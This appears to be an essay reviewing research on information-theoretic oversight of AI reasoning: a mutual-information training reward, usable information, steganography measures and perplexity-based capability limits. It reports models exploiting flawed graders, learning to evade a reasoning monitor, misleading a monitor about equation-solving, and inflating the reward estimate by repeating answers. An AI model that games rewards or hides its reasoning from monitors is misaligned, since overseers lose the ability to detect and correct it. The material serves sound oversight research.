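If a monitor can use reasoning only when it is informative about the output, developers could reward a model for making its reasoning informative. Anwar and colleagues tried this by having the model make 16 attempts at each prompt during training. For each attempt, they compare the probability of the output given its own reasoning with the average probability of that output across all 16 pieces of reasoning. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other 15. The average is 0.097, and the score is ln(0.8/0.097), or 2.11 nats. If the output is equally likely after all 16, the score is zero. They then divide the score by the output's length and cap the reward.

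The calculation uses no labels for honesty or cheating, and renaming the outputs wouldn't change the result. The result is a rare example of a quantity that doesn't depend on meaning but is directly useful for oversight.

They tested the reward on small open-weight models in three settings where flawed scoring let models earn full marks without doing the task. Programs had to pass only the tests the model could see, a mathematics grader accepted some wrong answers, and a third scorer checked only the syntax of formal mathematical statements, not their meaning. A second model read the reasoning and judged whether the first was exploiting the flaw.

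When the researchers rewarded only the flawed score, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply in the mathematics and formal-statement settings, although nothing in training rewarded the models for evading it. Adding a reward for passing the monitor's inspection made the monitor less accurate in all three settings, and the models still learned to exploit the flaws. When the researchers also added the mutual-information reward, the coding model stopped cheating during training and the mathematics model never started. The model writing formal statements still cheated, but less often. In the coding and mathematics settings, the monitor ended up about as accurate as when the researchers used correct labels to reward reasoning that led it to the right verdict.

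An AI judge also scored the final models' reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage, or how completely it explains the steps that led to the answer.

| Training reward | Coding | Mathematics | Formal statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed score only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Plus passing the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Plus mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The gains are large for coding and formal statements. In mathematics, the last two rows are nearly equal, even though the monitor was much less accurate without the mutual-information reward. Reasoning can apparently look complete and still omit information the monitor needs. The judge also rated how easy the reasoning was to follow, and every model scored at least 3.9 out of 4, including those whose monitors did badly.

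An overseer might use the quantity as an alarm instead of a reward. While the models were under pressure to pass the monitor, the estimate and the monitor's accuracy fell together in two settings, with rank correlations of 0.93 for coding and 0.87 for mathematics. For formal statements, the correlation was −0.1. When the researchers rewarded mutual information directly, the correlations dropped to 0.35 for coding and 0.04 for mathematics. Anwar and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the reasoning stayed informative despite the pressure. That is plausible, since two quantities that both stay high may vary too little to correlate strongly. But the drop also means that an overseer who trains on the measure can't then use changes in it to check her monitor.

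The estimate is also limited as an alarm because on average it is no higher than the true mutual information, and with 16 attempts it can never exceed ln 16, or 2.77 nats. A high estimate is therefore evidence that the reasoning is informative, but a low estimate doesn't prove that the reasoning is uninformative. An overseer couldn't use a low estimate in the first theorem to conclude that monitoring was hopeless.

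A model might also raise the score in unintended ways. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and told it about the reward in some runs.

| Reward and prompt | Accuracy | Estimate | Reasoning containing the answer at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only, standard prompt | 91.4% | 0.039 | 0.6% |
| Mutual information, standard prompt | 81.6% | 0.051 | 3.8% |
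| Mutual information, told that predictable answers are rewarded | 91.3% | 0.064 | 55.1% |
| Mutual information, told how the estimate works | 90.0% | 0.058 | 26.0% |

The judge found explicit attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of responses, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that the prompts made no meaningful difference to the estimate. That conclusion seems too generous, because telling the model that predictable answers were rewarded raised the estimate by 0.013, slightly more than the 0.012 that the reward added under the standard prompt. Over half of the reasoning then repeated the answer. Repetition doesn't harm monitoring, but it raises the score without necessarily revealing anything about how the model reached its answer.

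I(O;Z|X) is only an upper limit on I(Y;Z|X), so training may raise the first without raising the second. Anwar and colleagues prove that if training only adds information about the output, monitoring can't get worse for any property and must improve for at least one, though not necessarily the one the overseer cares about.

They think the reward worked well for coding because one behaviour, solving the task and explaining it truthfully, satisfied every part of the training. In a fourth setting they removed that option by rewarding small models for solving equations when the monitor predicted they would fail. Results with the mutual-information reward varied widely. Of five runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, one stopped trying to mislead the monitor, three misled it part of the time, and one misled it almost always. That last run also failed at the equations, yet it had by far the highest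 estimate of mutual information. The estimate uses the model's own probabilities, so it measures how much information the model can get from its own reasoning, and a monitor may get much less.

### What a reading of zero proves

Although high values guarantee an overseer little, a value of exactly zero does guarantee something, though less than it appears to.

Suppose a model receives an instruction either to run some tests or to skip them, and writes in its reasoning either that it will obey or that it will disobey. All four combinations are equally likely.

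| Instruction | Reasoning | Does it run the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Run them | Obey | Yes |
| Run them | Disobey | No |
| Skip them | Obey | No |
| Skip them | Disobey | Yes |

Seeing only the instruction or only the reasoning gives someone an even chance of guessing whether the tests ran, so each alone shares zero bits with the outcome. Together they determine the outcome and share 1 bit with it. This is why the theorem about monitors uses the mutual information between reasoning and property given the prompt, which is 1 bit here, rather than the plain mutual information, which is zero.

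Larger groups can behave the same way. Suppose 20 fair coins are tossed and Y is whether the number of heads is even. Any 19 of the coins carry no information about Y, but all 20 determine it. Of the 1,048,575 ways to choose one or more of the coins, only the full set gives any information about Y. An overseer who checked a network's activations one, two or three at a time could find nothing about a property that the activations together determine.

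If a variable has exactly zero mutual information with Y, seeing that variable alone can't help anyone guess Y, even with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers rely on this in the one-time pad, a cipher that combines each digit of a message with a random secret digit. The encrypted text alone has zero mutual information with the message, so no codebreaker can read it without the key. But an overseer of an AI system usually has only an estimate from a limited number of tests, which can't establish an exact zero, and the probabilities may change when the model is deployed.

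### Information that a reader can use

Other ciphers hide a message without removing any information. With RSA, a widely used cipher, anyone can encrypt a message using a public key, and someone with unlimited computing power could recover the message from the encrypted text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that the plain and encrypted texts therefore have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict. This encryption is a renaming, so the renaming proof applies, even though the encrypted text is useless to any actual reader.

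Their alternative, usable information, depends on who is reading. One first chooses a class of predictors, called V, such as all linear probes or all neural networks of a certain size. The class must include predictors that ignore the message. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprisal that any predictor in the class can achieve for Y without seeing the message X, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest it can achieve after seeing it. The usable information is the difference:

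I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. With a narrower class, processing a message can increase its usable information about something else, though it can never increase their mutual information. Decrypting a message, for example, can raise its usable information from almost nothing to a great deal. Usable information also depends on direction, since it may be easy to predict Y from X but very hard to predict X from Y.

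The model with the four combinations of instruction and reasoning shows how much the class of probe matters. A linear probe given both variables can't predict whether the tests ran, because neither variable consistently pushes the answer towards yes or no. The mutual information is 1 bit, but the usable information for linear probes is zero bits. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations inside a network, which may hold a lot of information about a property in a form that a simple probe can't extract. A null result from one kind of probe therefore doesn't rule out that another kind could find the information.

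Usable information also explains why reading a model's reasoning is useful. In the theorem about monitors, Y depends only on the prompt and the output, so an ideal monitor that had seen the output would learn nothing more about Y from the reasoning. A real monitor might learn more if one line of the reasoning described a cheat buried in thousands of lines of code. Anwar and colleagues note that their analysis leaves out this kind of advantage.

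Because V represents particular readers, it can also include an assumption about what reports mean. Suppose V contains only readers who ignore reports and readers who give 99% probability to whatever a report says. If a reporter always tells the truth about a fair coin, his reports carry 0.99 bits of usable information for this class. If he always lies, they carry none, because these readers do best to ignore him. Unlike mutual information, this measure distinguishes the liar from the truth-teller, but only because whoever chose the class included readers who take "heads" to mean heads. If V also contained readers who reverse every report, the two reporters would score the same.

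*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which is negative when a reader would have predicted better by ignoring the message. This resembles a test for whether the reader was misled, but calculating it requires the true answer and a choice of readers. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) adds a utility function and measures a hidden message by how much more it helps a reader who knows the code than a similar reader who doesn't.

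Researchers can estimate usable information from samples with a known margin of error, whereas mutual information between large sets of variables is hard to estimate. But the guarantee can require a lot of data. If no predictor ever gives an outcome a probability below 1%, Xu and colleagues' theorem requires about 1.3 million labelled examples to put an estimate within 0.02 nats of the truth with 90% confidence, before accounting for how flexible the predictors are. Actual errors are usually much smaller than the theorem's bound, but an overseer who wants a guarantee has to plan for the worst case.

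### Perplexity as a limit on capability

An overseer might not need to know what a model is pursuing if she could be sure it was too weak to do much harm. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed an information quantity, *perplexity*, for roughly this purpose. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

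Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it didn't see in training. Its logarithm, often called the loss, is the model's average surprisal per token. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news article, reports that OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal source code. If that is in nats, as is usual, the perplexity is about 2.7, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

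The loss equals the entropy of the text plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the text's true distribution and the model's predictions. Since the model can't change the entropy, a lower loss on the same text means better prediction. Pachocki considers better prediction central to progress in AI, because predicting text is equivalent to compressing it by Shannon's theorem about codes, and most other methods only use the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor.

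Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but described three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, sets out these drawbacks.

The most serious problem is that loss measures only the first stage of training. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving as its developers want. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

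Kaplan thinks developers could also evade such a limit at almost no cost by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is just as strong. And a limit on only the first stage of training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

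Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing perplexity figures but adds that they are hard to compare between companies, because they depend on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. If so, a limit on loss can't guarantee that any particular ability is absent.

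Perplexity is almost useless as a guide to what a model pursues. Suppose a developer makes two copies of a pretrained model, then trains one to report accurately and the other to tell users what they want to hear. Both have the same pretraining loss, because the developer measured it before they differed. Nobody proposed perplexity for that purpose. Pachocki wanted a measure of capability, and according to Kaplan, the proposal was that labs stop at each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

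Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that progress in monitoring deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. Kaplan suggests tracking three more things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, how much it speeds up AI research, and how well it can evade monitoring. Testers can measure a model's ability to evade monitoring only after someone has decided what the monitor should catch.
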